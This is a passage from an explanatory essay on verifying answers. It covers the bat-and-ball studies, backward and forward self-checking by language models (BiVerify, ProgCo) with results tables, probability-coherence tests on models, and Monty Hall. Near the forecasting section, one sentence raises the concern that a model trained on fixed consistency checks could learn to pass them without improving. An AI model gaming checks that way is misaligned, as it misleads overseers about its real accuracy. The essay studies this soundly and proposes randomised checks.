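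Repeating the calculation would not reveal the mistake, since $1.13 − $0.05 is $1.08 and five times that is $5.40. Putting $1.08 back into the original sentence would reveal it, because ARCO's price of $1.13 would then be 5 cents more than Chevron's, not 5 cents less. The right price at Chevron is $1.18 a gallon, or $5.90 for 5 gallons.

### How to tell whether the check is decisive

You can often tell in advance whether passing the check will prove an answer right. If the answer, x, determines a quantity whose exact value the text states or implies, and that quantity always rises, or always falls, as x rises, then only one value of x can match.

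All five problems in the earlier table meet this test. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, if the ball costs x cents, the total is 100 + 2x cents. The total rises as x rises, so we know before solving the problem that only one value of x can give 110. One person quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* solved it in much this way, by trying prices for the ball. A price of 2 cents gave a total of 104, and 6 cents gave 112, so the answer had to lie between them. He concluded that only 5 cents would give 110.

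The snail problem doesn't meet the test if the checker asks only whether the snail is out by day x, because the answer is "yes" for every day from day 8 onward. The chessboard and bridge problems don't meet it either, because their texts give no value to match.

If the quantity rises and then falls, two answers may pass. Suppose the problem is to find the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 meters and an area of 21 square meters. If one side is x, the other is 10 − x, and the area is x(10 − x). This rises until x is 5 and then falls, so it equals 21 when x is 3 and again when x is 7. An answer of 3 gives the right perimeter and area, and is wrong only because it is the shorter side.

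The rule shows that there is *at most* one solution, and there may be none. Suppose the driver goes to the town, 60 miles away, at 30 miles per hour and wants to average 60 for the round trip. The tempting answer is to return at 90, but that makes the trip 120 miles in 2 hours and 40 minutes, an average of 45. Every answer correctly fails the check, because the outward journey alone takes the two hours available for the whole trip, and no return speed, however high, can bring the average to 60.

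The rule applies only if the conditions come from the text, not from the solver's own equation. With 600 students, the equation 6S = P also has exactly one solution, but that solution is 3,600 professors.

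## When the one who checks shares the error

The bat-and-ball problem contains all the information needed to reject 10 cents, but a solver may skip the check, do half of it, or do all of it and still keep the wrong answer. Frederick's later research with Andrew Meyer of the Chinese University of Hong Kong found that looking again often doesn't help people who answer 10 cents. In 2005 Frederick had thought that noticing this error was practically the same as solving the problem, which would suggest that most of these people just need to look again.

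### Asking people to check

Meyer and Frederick's *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023) covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly about the bat-and-ball problem. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) describes five of the studies, in which 3,219 people saw the problem either on its own or with one of four warnings. The simplest warning, "Be careful! Many people miss this problem", raised the share of correct answers from 13 to 23 percent. Across warnings and samples, the change ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17.

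The warnings slowed people down. A reader of the paper gives some of the times in the comments on *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, a forum post about the paper. One warning was that many people miss the problem because they don't take the time to check. Workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk who saw this warning took 33 seconds instead of 22, but only 25 percent answered correctly, compared with 34 percent without it. In another sample, the time rose from 21 to 37 seconds and the share of correct answers from 43 to 52 percent.

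Meyer and Frederick then told people that 10 cents was wrong, in eight experiments with a total of 7,766 participants. In five of them, the hint "10 cents is not the answer" appeared next to the blank from the start. In the other three, it appeared after people had answered, and they could then change their answer. The hint raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 23 percentage points in the first design and by 16 to 22 in the second. Many people still answered incorrectly, and in some experiments most did.

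Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they answer 10 and switch to 5 after the hint, and "hopeless" if they can't or won't find the right answer even then. The second group is evidence against Frederick's earlier view, because they still didn't solve the problem after someone else had caught the error for them.

### Telling people the answer

Two further versions used a total of $110 and a difference of $100, which makes the right answer $5 and the tempting one $10. The first asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5 before responding. To check, they only had to work out that a $5 ball means a $105 bat, and that the two together cost $110. In a study of 2,002 people, this prompt more than doubled the share of correct answers, but only to 31 percent.

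Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* reproduces the second version, which stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter 5 in the blank. Of 1,001 people, 77 percent did.

| Version of the problem | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 13% | 87% |
| "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 23% | 77% |
| Suggests considering $10 | 19% | 81% |
| Suggests considering $5 | 31% | 69% |
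| States that the answer is $5 and asks for a 5 | 77% | 23% |

These figures come from different studies, so the smaller differences between rows may not mean much. The third row comes from Meyer, who commented on the forum post. Suggesting the wrong answer seems to have helped slightly, so part of the improvement from suggesting $5 may come from having people consider any specific answer.

The 23 percent in the last row is hard to believe, and several commenters blamed the survey. Participants had to complete it to reach something else online, so they had a reason to rush. Meyer replied that about 80 percent of the wrong answers were "10", which takes more work than copying a 5. About 18 percent of everyone who saw this version gave that answer.

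Another commenter suggested that people suspected a trick, because tests don't usually give away the answer. They would then have worked it out themselves and got 10. This explains the 10s better than rushing does, and it would make the last row weaker evidence that people can't recognize a right answer. It doesn't explain the other rows, where people weren't given the answer.

Low effort doesn't fully explain these errors either. Of 22 Yale undergraduates who made the usual error, 16 chose to receive $2 if their answer was right instead of $1 for certain, a choice that pays more on average only if they are more than 50 percent likely to be right. Meyer also cites an experiment in which Ben Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi a full month's salary, and solution rates rose by 13 percentage points.

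### Why the wrong answer survives

Most people seem to get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, according to Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a review of the paper. The resulting prices, $1.00 and 10 cents, differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check only roughly and accept a nearly right answer.

They tested this by reducing the price difference between the bat and the ball. People slowed down, and the share of correct answers rose from 14 to 57 percent. To see why a smaller difference might help, suppose the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs only 60 cents more than the ball. Subtraction now gives 50 cents for the ball and 60 cents for the bat. Those prices differ by 10 cents instead of 60, so even a rough check should reject them. (The right answer is 25 cents.)

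A rough check can't be the whole explanation, though. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes an experiment in which one group learned that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group worked out the prices from the bat-and-ball problem, and most of them got $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group wrongly said they did, but three quarters of the people who had come up with the prices themselves argued that they did.

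Both groups had the same two numbers to subtract, and the numbers would have passed a rough check in both. The three quarters doesn't include people who solved the problem correctly, which favors the first group a little, but much too little to explain the gap. Meyer concludes that a mistake, once made, often corrupts the reasoning that would reveal it. He also reports that time pressure greatly reduces solution rates, but encouraging people to take longer has little effect.

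People benefit much more when somebody else does the check for them. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, gave the bat-and-ball problem to 104 people and then showed them a short explanation of the arithmetic that rules out 10 cents and confirms 5 cents. Only 21 percent had solved the original problem, but 68 percent solved the next one, about a banana and an apple. The explanation both refuted the wrong answer and gave the right one, so the experiment doesn't show which part people needed. By contrast, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019), in *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, found that most people kept making the error even with practice and minimal feedback.

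### Doubt without correction

Wim De Neys and other psychologists argue that people who give the tempting answer often sense that something is wrong with it. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) compared the bat-and-ball problem with a version that had the same structure but no tempting wrong answer. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the other version. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, found a similar loss of confidence when people broke the conjunction rule, and when they relied on a personal description and ignored how common each group was.

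*Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* summarizes studies that found signs besides confidence. In these studies, people who gave an intuitive wrong answer took longer than on a matching problem without a conflict, and showed more activity in brain regions that researchers associate with detecting conflict.

These results don't contradict Meyer and Frederick's. People can feel a vague doubt without knowing which condition has failed or what the right answer is, and they can lose some confidence and still be far too sure. The 16 Yale students who bet on their wrong answers might have been even more confident on an easier problem. If De Neys's comparison problems are easier, difficulty may also explain part of the drop in confidence. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* therefore uses comparison problems that require work but have no tempting answer. Its author expects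 people who fall for a tempting answer to be more confident than people who get the comparison problems wrong.

Some people also get the right answer immediately. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies in which people first answered under time pressure while doing a second mental task, and then answered again. Boissin and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people who ended with the right answer had more often started with it than switched to it, though right first answers were rare overall.

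Meyer is skeptical because participants saw many versions of the problem and many of the quick right answers came late in the series, when participants may have been applying a method they had already worked out. Byrd's own research, in which people thought aloud, found correct answers without reflection at rates from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Whoever is right, a correct answer doesn't prove that the person checked it.

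### Working backward with a language model

Language models can also check their own answers, and one common method resembles the substitution check. It is called backward verification:

1. Hide one number in the problem.
2. Add the proposed answer to the problem as if it were a known fact.
3. Solve for the hidden number.
4. Compare the result with the number in the original text.

The number to be reached is hidden from the model, whereas someone asked whether two prices differ by $100 is given that number. But the model still has to interpret the remaining sentences correctly. The table shows the results of checking the answer "10 cents" by hiding each number in turn, first with the correct reading and then with "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" misread as "the bat costs $1.00".

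| Hidden number | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Total, $1.10 | $1.10 + $0.10 = $1.20: reject | $1.00 + $0.10 = $1.10: accept |
| Difference, $1.00 | $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90: reject | $1.10 − $0.10 = $1.00: accept |

With the misreading, 10 cents passes the check whichever number is hidden. The right answer would not pass, because a $1.00 bat and a 5-cent ball cost $1.05 together. The arithmetic is correct in every cell, and the check misses the error only because the solver and the checker misread the sentence in the same way. The same thing happens when someone tests 3,600 professors against the reversed equation 6S = P.

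In 2022 Weng and colleagues proposed a version of the method in which a model produced several candidate answers, used each one in repeated attempts to recover hidden information, and chose the candidate that succeeded most often. Key-condition verification, from 2024, extended this to questions without numbers by hiding an important word or phrase, such as a name. When the model failed to recover the hidden text, it answered again from a prompt that listed the rejected answers as probably wrong. In 2025 Song and colleagues introduced ProgCo, in which a model writes a program to check its answer and uses the result to revise it.

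*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check that runs forward. The model first tests its answer against the conditions in the problem. If the answer passes, the model tests, in order, whether each main claim in its solution follows from the ones before. If either check fails, the model revises the solution or the check and tries again, up to four checks in total. The system accepts a solution only if the same version passes in both directions. Software tools handle the algebra and arithmetic, but the model decides what to calculate and whether the solution has passed.

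### How often rechecking helps

Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition mathematics problems from five sets, including the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. They used seven model settings, six of them with small versions of DeepSeek, GPT or Gemini models. This gave 1,190 initial solutions, of which 543 were right and 647 were wrong. The table shows the results after rechecking.

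| Method | Final accuracy (initially 45.6%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 49.1% | 61 (9.4%) | 20 (3.7%) |
| ProgCo with Python tools | 50.3% | 79 (12.2%) | 23 (4.2%) |
| BiVerify, backward check only | 54.4% | 119 (18.4%) | 15 (2.8%) |
| BiVerify, forward check only | 61.4% | 210 (32.5%) | 22 (4.1%) |
| BiVerify, both checks | 65.7% | 261 (40.3%) | 22 (4.1%) |

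Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own solution, did best among the existing methods tested. It reached 52.2 percent, 13.5 points below BiVerify. Even with BiVerify, about 60 percent of the wrong answers remained wrong.

In 421 cases, the model ran one backward check and one forward check and then stopped, which means the original solution passed both. About 81 percent of these solutions were right, so BiVerify confirmed roughly 80 wrong ones, or 12 percent of all the wrong solutions. The other 88 percent, about 567, failed at least one check, but revision fixed only 261 of them. Most of the errors that survived in this experiment were therefore ones the model had detected but couldn't repair.

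The checks also failed many right answers. About 341 of the 543 passed both checks at the first attempt, so about 202, or 37 percent, failed at least one. Not all of these failures were false alarms, since the forward check is supposed to catch bad reasoning even when the final answer is right. Most did no lasting harm, because only 22 of the right answers ended up wrong.

BiVerify's overall gain probably overstates how well the models found errors. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 22.9 to 70.6 percent using the forward check alone, well above the 50.6 percent it initially scored with reasoning on. A model that goes through a solution step by step with software tools may be solving the problem again with more effort. In a test with DeepSeek Flash, BiVerify called the model about 28 times per problem on average.

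DeepSeek Flash with its reasoning mode on had the highest starting score, 88.8 percent. Its score was the same after BiVerify and fell to 83.5 percent with Self-Refine. Zou and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models often failed to find an error in their reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. Many people still did not find the right answer after Meyer and Frederick's hint, which told them only that 10 cents was wrong, not where they had gone wrong.

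### A new reader, a calculator or an earlier check

A new reader has no answer to defend, but one who has to solve the whole problem is likely to answer 10 cents too, since intuitive errors are common by definition. It is better to show the new reader just the two prices and ask how much they differ by. In the experiment with the $100 bat and the $10 ball, people who had been told the prices almost never got the difference wrong.

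In BiVerify, passing both checks raised the chance that a solution was right from 46 to 81 percent. If another checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes also approved the solution, the chance would rise to about 96 percent. A checker that shared all the first one's misreadings would approve the same wrong solutions, so its approval would add much less. BiVerify uses the same model to solve, check and revise, so we can't tell from this experiment how independent a different model's mistakes would be.

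A calculator or a program removes arithmetic slips, but the bat-and-ball error isn't an arithmetic slip. Given $1.00 + $0.10, a calculator correctly returns $1.10. Adding Python tools to ProgCo corrected 18 more of the 647 wrong answers but also made three more right answers wrong. Writing a program may still help the writer understand a sentence, as it seemed to in the cheesecake problem, but running the program doesn't test that understanding.

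Writing the check before seeing an answer should make it harder to defend a mistake. A solver could first write "price of bat − price of ball = $1.00" and later fill in the proposed prices to get $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90. This seems promising for people, because they judged the same prices so differently when they had come up with them themselves. BiVerify doesn't test the idea, because the model already has the proposed answer when it plans its backward check.

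The order doesn't help if the misreading comes first. A solver who has already taken the sentence to mean that the bat costs $1.00 will write "price of bat = $1.00", and the answer of 10 cents will pass the check. Copying the sentence word for word before turning it into an equation would at least give a later reader a chance to notice that the two don't match.

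## Conditional probabilities: checks that need several questions

A single conditional probability usually has nothing to contradict, so even a fresh reader with no answer to defend will rarely find fault with it. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 own a cat and 50 own a dog. The probability that a dog owner also has a cat could be as low as 0, if nobody owns both, or as high as 0.8, if all 40 cat owners have dogs. Without those counts, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The exceptions are questions where the condition determines the answer, such as the probability that a die shows an even number given that it shows a six.

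Three rules connect a conditional probability to other answers. The table applies them to the same 100 people, 10 of whom own both a cat and a dog. A means owning a cat and B means owning a dog.

| Rule | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) | 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.2 |
| Bayes' rule | P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.25 |
| Law of total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 |

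The product rule rearranges the definition of conditional probability. Bayes' rule follows from it because both sides equal P(A and B). The law of total probability splits the cat owners into those with dogs and those without, then applies the product rule to each group.

The first rule needs three answers and the other two need four. Three answers are enough for a weaker version of the last rule, because P(A) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities and must lie between them. Someone who thinks that 20 percent of dog owners and 60 percent of other people have cats can't coherently say that 70 percent of all people have them.

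### The medical test problem

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave doctors and medical students this problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 percent, meaning that 5 percent of healthy people test positive. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease? Johnson and Tubau (2015) report in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* that 45 percent answered "95 percent" and only 18 percent gave the right answer, 2 percent.

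Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, put the same question to 61 people at one hospital. Fourteen answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians and 2 of the 10 medical students (Science News, *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*). Twenty-seven answered 95 percent, according to the paper's count as quoted by Greenspun (2015) in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*.

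Out of 100,000 people tested, about 100 have the disease. The problem doesn't give the test's detection rate, so we can assume that it detects all of them. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5 percent, or 4,995, also test positive. That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 come from people with the disease, so the right answer is about 2 percent. If the test missed some cases, the answer would be lower.

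The answer "95 percent" passes when checked alone. The error shows up when we also ask what share of everyone tests positive. By the law of total probability, this is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.051. If 95 percent of those people had the disease, then by the product rule at least 0.051 × 0.95, or 4.8 percent, of the whole population would have it, which contradicts the 0.1 percent given in the problem.

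Adding the false positive rate makes the contradiction worse. If 95 percent of the people who test positive have the disease, the other 5 percent are healthy, and they make up about 0.25 percent of the population. But only one healthy person in 20 tests positive, so healthy people would make up about 5 percent of the population, and everyone else would be ill.

| Answers accepted so far | Share of people with the disease |
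|---|---|
| 95 percent of people who test positive have the disease | Anything above 0% and below 100% |
| 5.1 percent of everyone tests positive | 4.8% to 99.7% |
| 5 percent of healthy people test positive | 94.9% |
| *Stated in the problem* | *0.1%* |

Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, because people who make it ignore how common the disease is. With the same test, "95 percent" would be right if about 49 percent of the people taking it had the disease.

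One likely cause is confusing the probability of disease given a positive test with the probability of a positive test given disease. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research in which clinicians often made this mistake and solved such problems only 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the two probabilities are equal only if both are zero or the disease is exactly as common as positive results. Here, positive results are 51 times as common as the disease. The two probabilities can differ widely even with a better test. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* considers an equally rare disease and a test that is right for 99 percent of people with the disease and 99 percent of people without it. Someone who tests positive still has only a 9 percent chance of having the disease.

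This check is much easier if you count people. With probabilities, it is arguably as hard as the problem itself, since anyone who can work out 0.051 can divide 0.001 by it. Among 1,000 people, though, about 50 healthy ones test positive and only one person is ill, so "95 percent" can't be right. Johnson and Tubau describe a version with counts like these, which 72 percent of participants solved. That version also stated that the test never misses the disease, so the counts may not fully explain the result. Counts don't always help this much. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76 percent of participants failed to calculate this kind of probability correctly.

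### When people supply all the numbers

The medical test problem gives the prevalence, so we can check an answer against the text. If people have to estimate the prevalence too, we can only check whether their answers are consistent with each other.

Hamm and Smith (1998), in *The Accuracy of Patients' Judgments of Disease Probability and Test Sensitivity*, gave questionnaires to 184 patients in clinic waiting rooms. Each questionnaire described symptoms, a suspected condition and a test for it. Patients estimated how many of 100 people with those symptoms had the condition, how many cases the test would detect, and how many people without the condition it would correctly clear. They also estimated how many of 100 people who tested positive had the condition. We can calculate this last number from the first three answers using Bayes' rule.

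The table shows averages. The reference values combine published figures for the accuracy of the tests with three doctors' estimates of how common each condition was among people with the symptoms.

| Condition | Patients' direct estimate | Calculated from patients' other answers | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
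| Strep throat | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| HIV | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Slipped disk | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Heart attack | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The direct estimates were higher than the calculated ones for all six conditions, and the difference was statistically significant for five. But these gaps were a poor guide to the actual errors. For a slipped disk, the gap was 0.09, while the direct estimate was 0.68 too high. Patients thought 41 percent of people with the symptoms had a slipped disk, and the doctors thought 5 percent did. For strep throat, HIV and heart attacks, the calculated estimates were further from the reference values than the direct ones, so making patients' estimates coherent in this way would have made their average answers worse.

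Doctors can also start from a wrong number. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul. In one case, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10 percent, when the evidence suggested 0.2 percent. If a test never missed a case and had a 5 percent false positive rate, a doctor who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would put the probability of cancer after a positive result at 69 percent when starting from 10 percent, and at 4 percent when starting from 0.2 percent. Both sets of answers are coherent, so a coherence check would not reveal the wrong starting estimate.

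### The gambler's fallacy

After a coin lands heads four times in a row, someone may feel that tails is due and give it a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. This is wrong for a fair coin, but the answer alone doesn't violate the rules of probability, because it would be right for a process that tends to alternate.

Consecutive results from a hypothetical machine differ with probability 0.6, and its first result is equally likely to be heads or tails. The probability of tails is then 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. By the law of total probability, the overall probability of tails is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A person can therefore expect results to alternate and also believe, without contradiction, that heads and tails are equally common.

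Either of two further answers would produce a contradiction:

- The person agrees that the tosses are independent, meaning that earlier results don't affect later ones. Tails must then have the same probability after four heads as at any other time, which is 0.5.
- The person agrees that HHHHH and HHHHT are equally likely. By the product rule, P(HHHHT) = P(HHHH) × 0.6 and P(HHHHH) = P(HHHH) × 0.4, so the first sequence must be 1.5 times as likely as the second, whatever the probability of four heads.

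The second question is useful because it avoids the technical word "independent". But someone who answers that HHHHT is more likely, perhaps because it looks more random, does not contradict themselves. The tester then needs to state in the problem that the tosses are independent.

Expecting another head can also be coherent. If 1 coin in 100 has two heads and the rest are fair, four heads in a row raise the probability of heads on the next toss to about 0.57.

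### Inferring a hidden fact

In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tests whether a model's answers follow the law of total probability. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. The model sees some of the sources' track records but is not told which sources are careful. One source, the Gazette, reports that the plant will not close.

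The model answers five questions in separate sessions:

| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four answers determine the first, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

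Potash uses "residual" to mean the gap between a model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers. He measures it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Going from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as going from 33 to 50 percent. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash worded some questions three ways to separate residuals caused by unstable answers from those that persist across wordings. If a model's residuals on an item are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, and its answers are just unstable. Rewording doesn't remove the contradiction if they are +0.5, +0.3 and +0.4. The "lasting" column estimates the typical size of the residual that persists across wordings.

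| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Lasting incoherence | Correlation of residual with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
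| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual for different reasons. GLM's contradictions come mostly from instability, so averaging its answers over several wordings should help. Gemini's contradictions tend to remain when the questions are reworded. These estimates are rough because they come from only 83 comparisons on 57 items. The incoherence that persists across wordings is clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Opus's estimate is zero, but its 95 percent interval reaches 0.14, so it doesn't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT.

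When a synthetic item stated every number needed, the models were nearly perfect, with average residuals of at most 0.055. Verbal descriptions such as "usually" didn't cause large residuals by themselves. Six of the seven models had residuals of 0.11 or less on verbal items about diagnosing a faulty machine. The largest residuals, up to 0.80 for Haiku, came from verbal items about conjunctions.

On a separate set of items, two models made a recognizable mistake. In one item, technicians had charged 300 batteries either slowly or fast, and mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line. The question was how likely a battery picked at random from all 300 was to keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among the 196 batteries that the technicians had actually charged slowly. That figure is too high because older batteries were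 overrepresented in that group and did much better with slow charging than the others did.

DeepSeek's other answers were all correct. They put the older line's share of the batteries at 54 percent, and the success rate of slow charging at 79 percent for older batteries and 39 percent for newer ones. Those figures give 0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39, or about 0.605. GLM's answers contained the same mistake about fast charging, 0.375 when its other answers implied 0.275, and neither error can be seen without asking for the component probabilities.

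Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors, as the correlations in the table show. Part of this link is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two estimates were more than 0.5 apart, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but 28 percent for Haiku.

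Longer reasoning didn't seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working toward an answer. Those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. He didn't deliberately vary how long a model reasoned on the same prompt, so an experiment that did could still find an effect.

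The preprint has one author, and its comparisons between models use 95 items. It also uses only one phrasing for the conditional questions, which asks the model to suppose that a completely reliable check has revealed the hidden fact. Other phrasings might give different results.

### Choosing the questions

The errors a tester can find depend on the questions they ask. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything satisfies Bayes' rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 equals 0.5 × 0.5, and the law of total probability, because 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. But they violate the product rule, which requires an answer of 0.25 for "A and B" when they give 0.5.

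A weaker pull toward the middle has a similar effect. In Costello and Watts's noise model, people misread each memory with probability d. Their 2016 paper, *A model of conditional probability judgment*, extends the model to conditional questions. The table shows its predictions when d is 0.1, for two events that have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and both happen with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Correct probabilities | Average judgments | Discrepancy |
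|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.333 | 0.18 against 0.34 × 0.406 = 0.138 | 0.042 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.34 × 0.406 = 0.5 × 0.276 | 0 |
| Total probability | 0.5 = 0.3 × 0.333 + 0.7 × 0.571 | 0.5 = 0.34 × 0.406 + 0.66 × 0.548 | 0 |

One study tested whether 60 students' probability estimates followed three rules, using questions about Irish weather such as how likely a cold day is to be rainy. The average discrepancy was between −0.01 and 0 for Bayes' rule, between −0.02 and 0.02 for the law of total probability, and between 0.10 and 0.14 for the product rule. On average, the students therefore look coherent on the first two rules but not on the product rule, although individual students often deviated from all three.

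But people's answers don't always follow Bayes' rule on average. In *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017), participants judged whether a character named Chad was guilty. The researchers expected him to seem much more likely to be guilty once participants learned that he had wrecked a car. The participants' estimates were inconsistent with Bayes' rule across several analyses.

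For language models, too, some rules are more informative than others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year on ten rules, using questions whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee, and compared it with each model's Brier score. The correlation was 0.92 for the product rule and 0.20 for the law of total probability on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 and −0.11 on questions based on news articles. With a second measure of incoherence, the 0.20 rose to 0.77, so the weak correlation for the law of total probability depends partly on how incoherence is measured. The researchers tested few models, and better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

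Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent with that rule, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. A model trained on a fixed list of checks might learn to pass them without forecasting better. To make that harder, the researchers suggest choosing the checks at random for each question, or having a second system search for questions that the model will answer inconsistently.

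## Monty Hall, Bertrand's box and boy-or-girl: when one half is a consistent answer

Whether a consistency check finds an error can depend on which questions it includes. The popular answer to the Monty Hall problem, Bertrand's box and the boy-or-girl problem is one half. In the first two, a person can give that answer to the usual question without contradicting themselves, but one more question exposes the error. In the boy-or-girl problem, the extra question reveals no contradiction, and one half may well be right.

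Each puzzle depends on a reporting rule, the rule by which someone selects the information you receive. Mathematicians often call it the protocol. In Monty Hall, it is the rule the host uses to decide which door to open.

### The host's choice

Suppose the contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. He has a choice only if the car is behind door 1. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3.

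| Car | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | q/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

The host opens door 3 with a total probability of q/3 + 1/3, or (1 + q)/3. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(car behind door 1, given that he opens door 3) = (q/3) / ((1 + q)/3) = q/(1 + q)

In the usual version, the host chooses at random when he has a choice, so q is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3. Switching to door 2 therefore wins two times in three. In 600 shows, the car is behind each door about 200 times. The host opens door 3 in about 100 of the shows with the car behind door 1 and in all of the roughly 200 with the car behind door 2. The contestant's door therefore hides the car in about 100 of the 300 shows in which the host opens door 3.

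Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, points out that vos Savant didn't say in her 1990 column how the host chooses, although Selvin did in his 1975 letter. Even without knowing this, the contestant can tell that switching is never worse than staying, because the odds of door 2 against door 1 are 1 to q, and q can't exceed 1. A contestant who always switches also wins two thirds of the time whatever q is, because they win exactly when their first pick was wrong.

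Gill therefore prefers to treat the puzzle as a game between the contestant and the host. A contestant who picks a door at random and then switches wins with probability 2/3, even against a host who hides the car and opens doors in whatever way he thinks will make the contestant lose.

### One half for one door

Someone who answers "one half" when the host opens door 3 may be assuming that he opens door 3 whenever he can, perhaps because he stands next to it. Then q is 1, and q/(1 + q) is 1/2. In 600 shows, this host opens door 3 in all 200 with the car behind door 1 and all 200 with the car behind door 2, so staying and switching each win 200 of those 400 shows.

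A single answer of one half is therefore coherent if nobody has specified q. It is the highest coherent answer, because q/(1 + q) ranges from 0 to 1/2. An answer of 0.6 for door 1 would contradict the rules of the game for every value of q.

If the text states that the host chooses at random, an answer of one half conflicts with it. This host opens door 3 in half of all shows, so if the answer were one half, the product rule would put the car behind door 1 and have him open door 3 in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of shows. The text implies 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. But this check uses the same numbers as the solution, so anyone who thinks of it has nearly solved the puzzle. It also fails when the text doesn't give q.

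### The mirror question

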